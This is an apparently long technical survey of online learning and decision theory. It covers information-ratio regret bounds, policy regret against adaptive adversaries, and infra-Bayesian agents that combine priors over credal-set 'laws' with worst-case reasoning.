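The theorem also gives a way to prove upper bounds. If, for each prior, some learner has Bayesian regret of at most $B$, then the minimax regret is at most $B$. The learner can depend on the prior and need not be practical to run.

Such proofs often use the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for Bayesian bandit problems. For one round, it is

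$$\Gamma=\frac{(\text{expected regret in the round})^2}{\text{expected information gained about the best action}}.$$

The best action is the one with the lowest total loss at the end of the game. The information gained is the expected KL divergence between the learner's next posterior for the best action and its current one. Over the whole game, these gains add up to at most $\ln K$, because that is the most there is to learn about which of $K$ actions is best. If $\Gamma$ is never larger than some constant $\bar\Gamma$, the regret in each round is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma}$ times the square root of the information gained, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

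$$\text{Bayesian regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\ln K}.$$

A learner may have high regret in a round only if it learns a lot from it.

Thompson sampling has a small ratio under every prior. Let $\alpha(a)$ be the posterior probability that action $a$ is best, $m(b)$ the expected loss of action $b$ in the current round, and $m(b\mid a)$ its expected loss if $a$ is best. The learner draws its action from $\alpha$, so its expected regret in the round is $\sum_a\alpha(a)\big(m(a)-m(a\mid a)\big)$. Under bandit feedback, the square of this is at most

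$$K\sum_a\alpha(a)^2\big(m(a)-m(a\mid a)\big)^2\;\le\;K\sum_{a,b}\alpha(a)\alpha(b)\big(m(b)-m(b\mid a)\big)^2.$$

The last sum measures how much the loss of the action played depends on which action is best. Pinsker's inequality bounds this sum by half the information gained. The ratio is therefore at most $K/2$, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{(KT\ln K)/2}$. With full information, the same learner has a ratio of at most 1/2, which gives exactly Hedge's bound, $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$.

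For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 339 with bandit feedback and 107 with full information. Russo and Van Roy assumed independent rounds, but *Bandit Convex Optimization* points out that their argument works for any prior on sequences. By the minimax theorem, some bandit learner therefore has regret of at most 339 on every sequence, which is half the bound for EXP3.

The main application in *Bandit Convex Optimization* is to convex losses on the interval $[0,1]$. The proof replaces the interval with a grid of $T$ points. A ratio of $T/2$ would make the bound useless, so the proof has to use convexity. Without it, a prior could make the loss low at a single point that the learner would almost surely never find. But if a convex loss is lower at some point than the minimum of the expected loss, it must also differ from the expected loss at many points between that point and the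 minimizer of the expected loss.

The Bayesian learner in the proof uses this. At least half the time, it plays the point with the lowest expected loss. Otherwise it samples from the posterior, after removing points that are very unlikely to be best or would not be worth playing even if they were. It can learn about distant points from the ones it plays anyway, which keeps the ratio to order $\ln T$. The regret is of order $\sqrt T\ln T$ under every prior, so some learner achieves this against every sequence. The paper doesn't describe such a learner, and the best explicit method it gives, EXP3 on an unevenly spaced grid, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

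### From existence proofs to algorithms

The two-action game shows why the theorem doesn't provide an algorithm. If the losses are fair coin tosses, every learner is optimal, including one that always plays action 1. That learner has a regret of $T$ if action 1 always loses and action 2 never does. A Bayesian who believed the losses were coin tosses would have no reason to prefer the action that has done better so far, because past tosses don't predict future ones. Cover's learner does prefer that action, which protects it against other sequences.

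*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) describes the general problem that the adversary's optimal strategy "does not give a handle on" the learner's. According to the paper, Rakhlin and colleagues remedied this in 2012 by applying the minimax theorem only to the rounds after the current one. The learner treats the current round as adversarial and later rounds as random, as Cover's learner does.

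Under bandit feedback, the solution came through mirror descent. Zimmert and Lattimore started from the observation that, for bandits with $K$ actions, the Bayesian bounds were always exactly half the corresponding bounds for mirror descent (with entropy, for example, about 339 and 679). They proved that mirror descent's stability term also controls Bayesian regret, which explained the difference and led them to better bounds for mirror descent. But their proof turned adversarial analyses into Bayesian ones, which Lattimore and György call "somehow in the wrong direction", since a worst-case bound is already the stronger result.

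Lattimore and György proved the more useful direction, that if the information ratio is bounded, mirror descent with suitable loss estimates and exploration has the same regret bound on every sequence. In each round, the learner chooses its exploration and loss estimates by solving a convex optimization problem. The learner is therefore explicit, but it may not be practical because the problem may have infinitely many dimensions.

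Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, replace the loss estimates with beliefs. Their learner has no fixed prior. In each round, it invents the belief that would be hardest for it and updates that belief with Bayes' rule. It carries forward only a distribution $q_t$ over which action is best, which starts out uniform. Then in round $t$:

1. The learner considers beliefs $\nu$ about the current losses and the best action $a^*$ together. It finds a distribution $p_t$ over actions and a belief $\nu_t$ that solve
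$$\min_p\max_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(a_t)-\ell(a^*)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu(a^*\mid a_t,\text{observed loss}),\,q_t\big)\Big].$$
2. It draws $a_t$ from $p_t$ and observes the loss.
3. It updates $\nu_t$ on this observation, keeps the resulting distribution over the best action as $q_{t+1}$, and discards the rest.

Xu and Zeevi call the expectation in step 1 the algorithmic information ratio (AIR), although it is a difference. It is large if the learner expects high regret, expects to learn little, and does not have to move far from $q_t$. Because $\nu_t$ maximizes it, no small shift towards another belief can increase it. This holds even for a shift towards certainty about the true losses and any particular best action $a$, from which it follows that

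$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell_t(a_t)-\ell_t(a)\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{AIR}_t+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\ln\frac{q_{t+1}(a)}{q_t(a)}\Big].$$

The adversary's losses don't have to resemble the belief. When we add up the rounds, the logarithms telescope, and their total is at most $\ln K$ because $q_1(a)=1/K$ and no probability exceeds 1. If the information ratio is at most $\bar\Gamma$, each $\mathrm{AIR}_t$ is at most $\eta\bar\Gamma/4$, so the regret is at most

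$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,\bar\Gamma\,T}{4}.$$

The best $\eta$ makes this $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\ln K}$, the same as the Bayesian bound. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, an explicit learner therefore achieves the 339 that the minimax theorem had only shown to be possible. (Against an adaptive adversary, this bounds the pseudo-regret.)

In a second version, the learner plays $p_t=q_t$, as in Thompson sampling, and optimizes only the belief. The guarantee is weaker, about 1,420 in the same example, but in experiments a simplified form of this learner performed much better than EXP3, about as well as Thompson sampling when the losses came from fixed distributions, and better than Thompson sampling when the distributions changed. Xu and Zeevi attribute this robustness to the learner discarding its beliefs about the losses after every round. For convex losses in $d$ dimensions, their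 only bound on the running time grows exponentially with $d$.

### Good performance under one prior

The minimax theorem doesn't justify choosing a convenient prior. Suppose a learner believes that action 1 loses with probability 0.4 in each round and that action 2 loses otherwise. Its best rule is to play action 1 every round. Under its own prior, its expected regret over 100 rounds is below 0.1, because action 2 rarely comes out ahead. But if action 1 loses every round, its regret is 100. Cover's learner has a regret of 3.98 on every sequence in which exactly one action loses each round, so its worst-case regret is much lower, although it does worse on average if the first learner's prior is right.

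A prior that allows for some uncertainty may still exclude the losses the learner faces. Thompson sampling learns the loss distributions from data, but its prior includes only distributions that stay the same over time, so none of its hypotheses described the shifting losses on which it failed in Zimmert and Seldin's experiments.

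## What does comparison with the best fixed action leave out?

Regret evaluates every fixed action on the losses the learner actually faced. This is a fair comparison if those losses would have been the same whatever the learner did, as with the weather, or with share prices for an investor too small to move them. But if the environment reacts to the learner, another action would have led to different losses later, and regret doesn't account for this. A learner can then have zero regret and still do much worse than it could have.

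### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Subtracting a payoff from 5 and dividing the result by 5 turns it into a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner plays 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

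| Learner | Total payoff | Best fixed action against the same opposing moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10,004 | 10,004 (defecting) | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 30,000 | 50,000 (defecting) | 20,000 |

Against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting earns about 1 per round and always cooperating earns 3, yet only the cooperator has regret. Tit-for-tat defects against the defector in every round after the first, and defecting is the best reply to those defections. The regret calculation doesn't account for the fact that the learner's own defections caused them.

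Any learner with low regret earns little more than 1 per round on average against tit-for-tat. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret against always defecting. A learner with regret $R$ therefore cooperates in at most $R$ rounds, and tit-for-tat cooperates in at most $R+1$. The learner's total payoff is then at most $T+4(R+1)$. Hedge's expected regret is at most about 294 in these units, so its average payoff is at most about 1.12 per round.

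The example comes from *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, where de Farias and Megiddo conclude that minimizing regret makes sense only if nature's choices don't depend on the learner's. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) add that when both players use tit-for-tat, both have linear regret. Yet in the infinitely repeated game, neither player could do better by changing its strategy while the other kept using tit-for-tat.

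### Policy regret

To take reactions into account, we can write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ of all the learner's actions so far. Ordinary regret, also known as external regret, compares the learner's loss with $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe this as a situation that cannot occur, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays $a$. They propose policy regret instead:

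$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

The benchmark is now the loss the learner would have incurred by playing $a$ from the start, with the adversary reacting to those plays. Against an oblivious adversary, the two definitions agree. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating has a policy regret of zero, while always defecting has a policy regret of 19,996 in payoff units.

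Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can lower its ordinary regret without lowering its loss. If some action always leads the adversary to make every action lose 1 in the next round, a learner that repeats it loses 1 in every round after the first. It still has almost no regret, because every other action also loses 1 in those rounds.

Low policy regret doesn't imply low ordinary regret either. A learner whose average payoff against tit-for-tat approaches 3 must cooperate in almost every round, which gives it linear ordinary regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, call the two measures incompatible for this reason, but prove that the conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. Hedge and EXP3 are stable because changing the opponent's last few moves barely changes their next move. Low regret on both measures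 doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma still end up defecting, and have little policy regret only because a few rounds of cooperation by one would not have changed the other's behaviour.

### What the adversary can remember

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary chooses an action that the learner plays first with probability at least $1/K$, and at least one of the $K$ actions must meet this condition. If the learner plays that action first, every action loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise no action ever loses anything. The learner's expected loss is therefore at least $(T-1)/K$, or about 1,000 with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, while always playing any other action would have lost nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because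 all the actions have the same loss in every round.

A mistake against this adversary has permanent consequences, so the learner can't recover by learning from it. Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary's losses depend only on the learner's current action and its previous $m$ actions. The learner divides the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, plays one action throughout each block, and gives the block's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm such as EXP3. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the losses no longer depend on actions from earlier blocks, so they are the same as if the learner had always played the current action.

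Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round. With blocks of ten rounds, cooperating earns an average of 3 per round, or 2.7 after a block of defection. Defecting earns 1, or 1.4 after a block of cooperation. Cooperation is now clearly better, so an algorithm given only these averages will learn to cooperate. The algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo works similarly, with blocks that grow over time.

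If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret with blocks is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For EXP3, the first term is of order $\sqrt{T\tau}$. It grows with the block length $\tau$ because longer blocks leave fewer decisions to learn from. The second term accounts for the rounds at the start of each block, when the losses still depend on actions from the previous block. Blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds balance the two terms and give policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

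### Why switching costs slow learning down

Switching costs are a simple case of an adversary with a memory of one round. The underlying losses don't depend on the learner's earlier actions, but the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action, like an investor who pays a commission on each trade. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that with switching costs and bandit feedback, no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $T^{2/3}$.

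In the proof, the loss of action 1 follows a random walk, and the loss of action 2 follows the same walk shifted up or down by $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which doesn't show which action is better. It has to switch to find out, and each switch gives only a noisy measurement of the shift. In a game of a million rounds the shift is 0.01, so the learner needs on the order of 10,000 switches to find the better action, each of which adds 1 to its total loss. If it switches much less often, it can't tell which action is better and loses about 0.01 per round, which is also on the order of 10,000 over the whole game.

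These random walks can leave any fixed interval, but *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved the same rate, up to logarithms, for losses in $[0,1]$. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has now determined the rate up to a constant factor. It is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\big(\ln(2+T/K)\big)^{2/3}}$$

as long as this is below $T$, so playing a single action throughout each block is slightly worse than optimal. Gan's learner switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to the losses it observes near a switch.

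The known rates, up to logarithmic factors, are:

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Fixed memory of at least two rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

With full information, a learner can compare the actions without switching, so switching costs do not change the rate.

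### Games with states

In many problems, an action changes the situation in which the learner next chooses. A Markov game models this with episodes of $H$ steps. At each step, both players see the current state and act, and their actions together determine the learner's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The learner chooses a policy, which gives an action for every state and step. The natural analogue of the best fixed action is the best fixed policy in hindsight, evaluated against the policies the opponent actually used.

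Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that competing with this policy can be hopeless if the learner doesn't see the opponent's actions. Over $T$ episodes, the regret can be of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H\,T},\;T\big\}.$$

The game resembles a combination lock. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and only one lies on the path to a high reward at the end. The correct action depends on the state's label and on a secret bit for that step. The secret bits stay the same throughout the game, but the opponent randomly chooses in each episode which label lies on the path. The learner therefore can't tell from the states whether it has made a mistake, so its only useful feedback is the reward at the end. With $H$ steps, finding the right policy is as hard as a bandit problem with $2^H$ actions. For 20 steps that is about a million actions,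 and regret grows linearly for roughly the first million episodes.

The opponent in this proof doesn't react to what the learner did in earlier episodes, so the strong benchmark can be unattainable even without the problem that policy regret addresses.

Seeing the opponent's moves doesn't always help. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example with a single state, where the learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent's final move of the episode and nothing otherwise. The opponent chooses all its moves at random, so its earlier moves don't help predict the final one, and every learner wins half the episodes on average. But suppose the benchmark includes policies that depend on the opponent's earlier moves in the episode. With 21 steps there are about a million possible sequences of the first 20 moves, so in 1,000 episodes hardly any sequence occurs twice. A policy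 chosen in hindsight can match the move that followed each sequence and win nearly every episode, so the learner's regret is about 500.

Policy regret is also harder to control in games with states. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that it can grow linearly until the number of episodes is comparable to the number of policies, even if the opponent always reacts to the learner's latest policy by the same rule. A game with two actions, five states and ten steps has $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) deterministic policies. Policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ becomes possible if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, because the learner can then predict the response to a policy it hasn't tried. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to games in which the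 learner only partly observes the state.

### Infinitely many actions

Adversarial guarantees for infinitely many actions require each round's loss to be a regular function of the action, as in the linear and convex bandit problems. The loss function may otherwise change arbitrarily from round to round.

Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day. A slightly longer red light might make many drivers change their route at once, so a tiny change in the action can abruptly change traffic quality. Stochastic methods don't suit this problem either, because traffic varies with events in the city and drivers adapt to earlier settings.

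Kosoy suggests requiring only the set of possible outcome distributions to be regular. In a simplified version of the example, the residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, which the algorithm can learn. The split between the two destinations may depend on the lights in any way, even abruptly.

### Restricting the adversary or weakening the benchmark

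These results leave two main options. One is to keep a strong benchmark and restrict the adversary, as the theorems on bounded memory and similar responses do. The argument for a strong benchmark is that a learner should get credit for influencing its environment. In an example from Nguyen-Tang and Arora, a government sets tax rates and citizens respond, perhaps by moving elsewhere. Policy regret compares the government's results with those of the best tax policy, taking into account how citizens would have responded to that policy. A government would want to know this, but the guarantee can fail if the assumption about how citizens respond is wrong.

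Another restriction limits how precisely the adversary can aim. A smoothed adversary must draw its choice in each round from a distribution whose density, relative to a known base distribution, is at most $1/\sigma$. Suppose that in each round a learner sees a number between 0 and 1 and guesses whether it lies above a hidden threshold. An unrestricted adversary can always pick the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold and toss a coin for the answer. The learner is then wrong half the time, although some threshold fits all the answers. If the base distribution is uniform and $\sigma=0.1$, a smoothed adversary can put a probability of at most 1% on any interval of length 0.001. Once the interval that could contain the threshold is that short, the learner is wrong in at most 1% of rounds on average. According to Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability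 of Robust Bandits*, this restriction makes online learning as easy as learning from independent samples, and the benchmark is still the best hypothesis in hindsight.

The other option is to let the adversary react freely and compare the learner only with the maximin value, which is what it could have guaranteed if it had known the rules that bind the adversary. Tian and colleagues call this "a more modest goal" and give a learner with sublinear regret against it. In their combination lock, the opponent controls the path and the reward, so nobody can guarantee the high reward, and missing it does not count as regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, adopt this benchmark partly because it avoids that impossibility result. Kosoy describes the weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff for assuming less about the environment.

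This drawback is greater when the rules determine less. If the learner in the prisoner's dilemma assumes nothing about its opponent, it can guarantee only 1 per round, by defecting, so it still has no regret if it always defects against tit-for-tat. But if the true hypothesis is that the opponent copies the learner's previous move with a probability of at least 0.9, always cooperating guarantees an average of at least 2.7 per round, and a learner that keeps defecting has large regret.

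Irreversible mistakes remain a problem under the weaker benchmark. Suppose each action has its own hypothesis, under which playing that action first ruins all later rounds and nothing else does any harm. Someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee a loss of zero, but a learner that doesn't know it may ruin all later rounds with its first action. Appel and Kosoy exclude such cases by assuming that the set of outcome distributions the true hypothesis allows for an action is the same in every round. The environment's choice from that set may depend on everything the learner has done, but no early mistake can prevent the learner from matching the benchmark in later rounds.

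## How does an infra-Bayesian agent combine a prior with worst-case reasoning?

An agent that assumes nothing about its environment can usually guarantee very little, while a Bayesian needs a probability for everything. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that give probabilities for some aspects of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent averages over its hypotheses with a prior, as a Bayesian does, but assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open.

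From here on, agents maximize rewards between 0 and 1 instead of minimizing losses, as in most of the literature on this subject.

### Ellsberg's urns and credal sets

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Daniel Ellsberg made the standard illustration, a choice between bets, famous in 1961. In the version Kosoy uses, urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Someone draws a ball from each urn. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball from the chosen urn has that colour.

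People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets on urn II less than the bets on urn I. No Bayesian can have these preferences. If $q$ is the probability of red in urn II, the two bets on that urn are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$ dollars. These add up to 100, as do the values of the two bets on urn I, so the bets on urn II cannot both be worth less than those on urn I.

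A person can instead describe urn II with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, none weighted above another. With two colours, this is an interval of probabilities. Suppose the interval for red is $[0.4, 0.6]$, and the person values each bet by its worst expected payoff. A bet on red is then worth $40, because the probability of red might be 0.4, and a bet on black is also worth $40, because the probability of red might be 0.6. The bets on urn I are still worth $50.

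The general rule for a credal set $C$ is to choose the action with the best worst case:

$$\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a)].$$

Requiring the set of distributions to be convex does not affect decisions under this rule. Suppose a person knows only that the probability of red is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. Making the set convex adds the probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. Each added distribution is a mixture of distributions already in the set, and its expected payoff is at least the lowest of theirs, so the worst case stays the same.

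Randomizing can help a person who faces a credal set, whereas a Bayesian never gains from it. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn II, the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50 instead of $40. Mathematically, this is a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the distribution. Kosoy points out that this opponent need not exist and represents aversion to the Knightian part of the uncertainty.

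### From credal sets to laws

An agent that acts repeatedly needs hypotheses about whole histories, which depend on its policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible past. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, therefore assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over histories. One way to build a law is to take a set of environments, find the distribution over histories that a given policy produces in each, and assign that policy the closed convex hull of these distributions.

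The earlier prisoner's dilemma hypothesis, that the opponent copies the learner's previous move with probability at least 0.9, is a law. If the learner always cooperates, this law allows the opponent to cooperate with any probability between 0.9 and 1 in each round after the first.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy gives another example, in which the world is an infinite sequence of bits. A law requires half of them, say the even-numbered ones, to be zero and leaves the others open. Filan asks why the agent shouldn't average over everything the law allows, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy answers that any such average would commit the agent to definite predictions about the open bits too. An agent with limited computing power can use only averages it can compute, so it would be certain that the open bits come from a process of limited complexity. That may be false, and an agent that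 uses the law doesn't have to assume it.

### The decision rule

Let $r$ be the average reward per round in a history. The worst expected reward that a law $\Lambda$ allows for a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

An agent with prior weights $w_i$ on the laws $\Lambda_i$ chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\,V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi).$$

Suppose an agent has a single round, two actions that either succeed (reward 1) or fail (reward 0), and two laws:

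| Law | Prior | Probability that a succeeds | Probability that b succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.05 |

The worst case for action a is 0.5 under law 1 and 0.2 under law 2, which gives $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.2=0.44$. For action b the sum is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.05=0.49$, so the agent picks b.

In conversation with Filan, Kosoy describes an equivalent procedure. The agent picks one distribution from each law and averages them, using the prior as weights. The averages from all possible picks form a new credal set, to which the agent applies the ordinary worst-case rule. In the example, *a* succeeds with a probability between 0.44 and 0.78 in this set, and *b* with probability 0.49.

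The combined set is much smaller than the set of everything that either law allows, in which a's probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent of this kind for simple problems. Their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, calls the weighted combination a classical mixture and the unweighted one a Knightian mixture.

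### Maximin regret and infra-regret

The maximin value of a law is the best expected reward that an agent can guarantee if the law is true:

$$V^*_\Lambda=\max_\pi V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

It is 0.6 for law 1, where b is the safer action, and 0.2 for law 2, where a is. The maximin regret of a policy under a law is its shortfall from this value in the worst case, $V^*_\Lambda-V_\Lambda(\pi)$. Infra-regret is the average of the maximin regret over the prior:

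$$\sum_i w_i\big(V^*_{\Lambda_i}-V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi)\big).$$

Action a has a maximin regret of 0.1 under law 1 and 0 under law 2, so its infra-regret is 0.08. Action b has a maximin regret of 0 under law 1 and 0.15 under law 2, so its infra-regret is 0.03. The prior-weighted maximin value, here 0.52, doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimizing infra-regret is the same as following the decision rule.

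Three other rules all favour action a:

| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian: prior-weighted worst case | 0.44 | 0.49 | b |
| Maximin over everything either law allows | 0.20 | 0.05 | a |
| Minimax regret: largest maximin regret across the laws (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.15 | a |
| Bayesian using the midpoint of each interval | 0.61 | 0.49 | a |

The maximin and minimax-regret rules ignore law 2's low prior of 0.2. The Bayesian uses the prior but also assigns a probability of 0.7 to a under law 1, although nothing in that law favours 0.7 over 0.5 or 0.9.

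The infra-Bayesian agent would switch to action a if the prior probability of law 1 fell below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both actions have an infra-regret of 0.06. This is also the smallest worst-case regret across the two laws that an agent can achieve by randomizing, and it does so by picking a with probability 0.6. The minimax theorem therefore works here as it did for ordinary regret, except that the hardest prior is now over laws.

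Infra-regret also depends on how we divide the prior into laws, but the best policy doesn't. If we treated the combined credal set as a single law, b would have no infra-regret. With two laws, b has an infra-regret of 0.03, which is the value of finding out which law is true.

More than one law can be true at once. If an opponent always copies the learner's previous move, then a law saying that it copies with probability at least 0.9 is true, and so is one saying at least 0.5. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low maximin regret under every law must do about as well as the highest maximin value among the true ones. The agent therefore can't settle for what a vague law guarantees when a more informative true law guarantees more.

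### When the best policy learns

A class of laws is learnable if some policy has a maximin regret per round that goes to zero under every law in the class as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The policy may depend on $T$ but not on the true law. If a learnable class is countable and the prior gives every law in it a positive weight, an agent that follows the decision rule will learn the class.

The proof is short. Take a policy that learns the class. A finite number of laws carry almost all the prior weight, and the policy's regret under each of them goes to zero. The remaining laws have very little weight, and regret per round never exceeds 1, so the policy's infra-regret also goes to zero. The agent's policy has the smallest possible infra-regret, so its infra-regret goes to zero as well. Finally, no single law can contribute more than the whole sum:

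$$V^*_{\Lambda_i}-V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\text{infra-regret of }\pi}{w_i}.$$

If the infra-regret is 0.01 per round, for example, a law with a prior of 0.2 has a regret of at most 0.05 per round. For a law with a prior of 0.001, the bound is useless until the infra-regret has fallen much further. (How fast regret can fall is a separate question, which depends on the shape of the credal sets.)

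The decision rule also applies to classes that no agent can learn, such as those in which a wrong first action ruins all later rounds. For these classes, the agent still chooses the policy that is best under its prior, but it is not guaranteed to approach the maximin value of the true law.

### Bayes at one end, pure maximin at the other

If every law contains a single distribution for each policy, the agent has nothing to minimize over and is an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this by giving their agent and a Bayesian the same hypotheses in four two-armed bandit problems. The two agents' choices and regret were identical.

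With only one law, the agent is a pure maximin agent. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the success probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown mechanism could change both in every round. Their agent always chose arm 2, which guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.4 per round, and would have done so even if arm 1 had kept giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. But such an agent can't learn anything useful. To exploit a good arm 1, it would need a second law under which arm 1 is reliably good, and enough prior weight on that law to make arm 1 worth testing.

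Kosoy has also suggested replacing the prior on laws with a credal set of priors and minimizing the largest infra-regret over that set. This quantity is the ordinary infra-regret if the set contains one prior, and the worst-case regret over laws if it contains all priors. In the example, suppose the prior of law 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The largest infra-regret is then 0.08 for a and 0.09 for b, so the agent picks a. If the lower limit were 0.5, the largest infra-regret for b would fall to 0.075, and the agent would pick b.

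An older rule from statistics has a similar structure. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes Yager's proposal, which assigns probabilities to sets of states, finds each action's largest regret within each set, and averages those regrets, weighted by the sets' probabilities. The rule reduces to minimax regret when there is only one set, and to Bayesian expected utility when each set contains a single state.

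Within a set, Yager's rule measures regret by comparing an action with what would have been best in each state, whereas infra-regret compares it only with what the agent could have guaranteed. If we treat each possible pair of success probabilities as a state, action b has a regret of up to 0.3 under law 1, since a might have succeeded with probability 0.9. Yager's average is then 0.29 for b and 0.08 for a, so an agent following his rule chooses a. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't count the missed chance of 0.9 as regret, because no policy could have guaranteed it.

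### Pessimism about the likeliest models

Other agents combine a prior with a worst case in a different order. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent whose hypotheses are complete world-models, each giving a probability for everything. The agent updates a prior over these models with Bayes' rule, then selects them in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. It follows the policy whose worst case across those models is best.

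The weights determine only which models the agent considers. Suppose we replace each law in the example with a single model that uses the lowest probability the law allows for a. If $\beta$ is 0.75, the first model is enough, and the agent picks b. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent must include both models, and it picks a because 0.2 is better than 0.05. The second model has no effect in the first case and determines the choice in the second, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent gives it a weight of 0.2 in both.

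Cohen and Hutter also use pessimism for a different purpose, which is to prevent harmful actions that the designers never thought to forbid. Their agent can ask a mentor to act in its place, and they prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's while the probability of asking goes to zero. For a suitable class of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will probably never cause a given kind of event unless that kind of event has happened before.

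These proofs assume realizability. Under that assumption, the predictions of the models at the top of the list all come to match the true environment's, so the agent has less and less to be pessimistic about. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assume that any of its laws describes the environment completely, and its pessimism about what the true law leaves unspecified may never fade.

### Why the worst case and not the best?

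Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why the agent must assume the worst within each law. As far as Shah could tell, the theory's results would also hold for an agent that assumed the best, with suitable changes elsewhere. Risk aversion seemed to him a weak justification, since people's risk aversion is very different from worst-case reasoning.

Kosoy justifies worst-case reasoning by the guarantees it gives. If the class of laws is learnable and the environment satisfies one of them, the agent's long-run reward will be at least that law's maximin value. An agent that assumes the best case has no similar guarantee. Under law 1 it would pick a because a could yield 0.9, but it might get only 0.5, when b would have given it 0.6.

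This is a good reason for someone who wants a lower bound on performance. It is less persuasive to someone who would accept a small risk of 0.5 for a good chance of 0.9, but a law cannot express the size of that risk. When the agent has evidence about where in the interval the probability lies, Kosoy and Appel add a more precise law to the prior.

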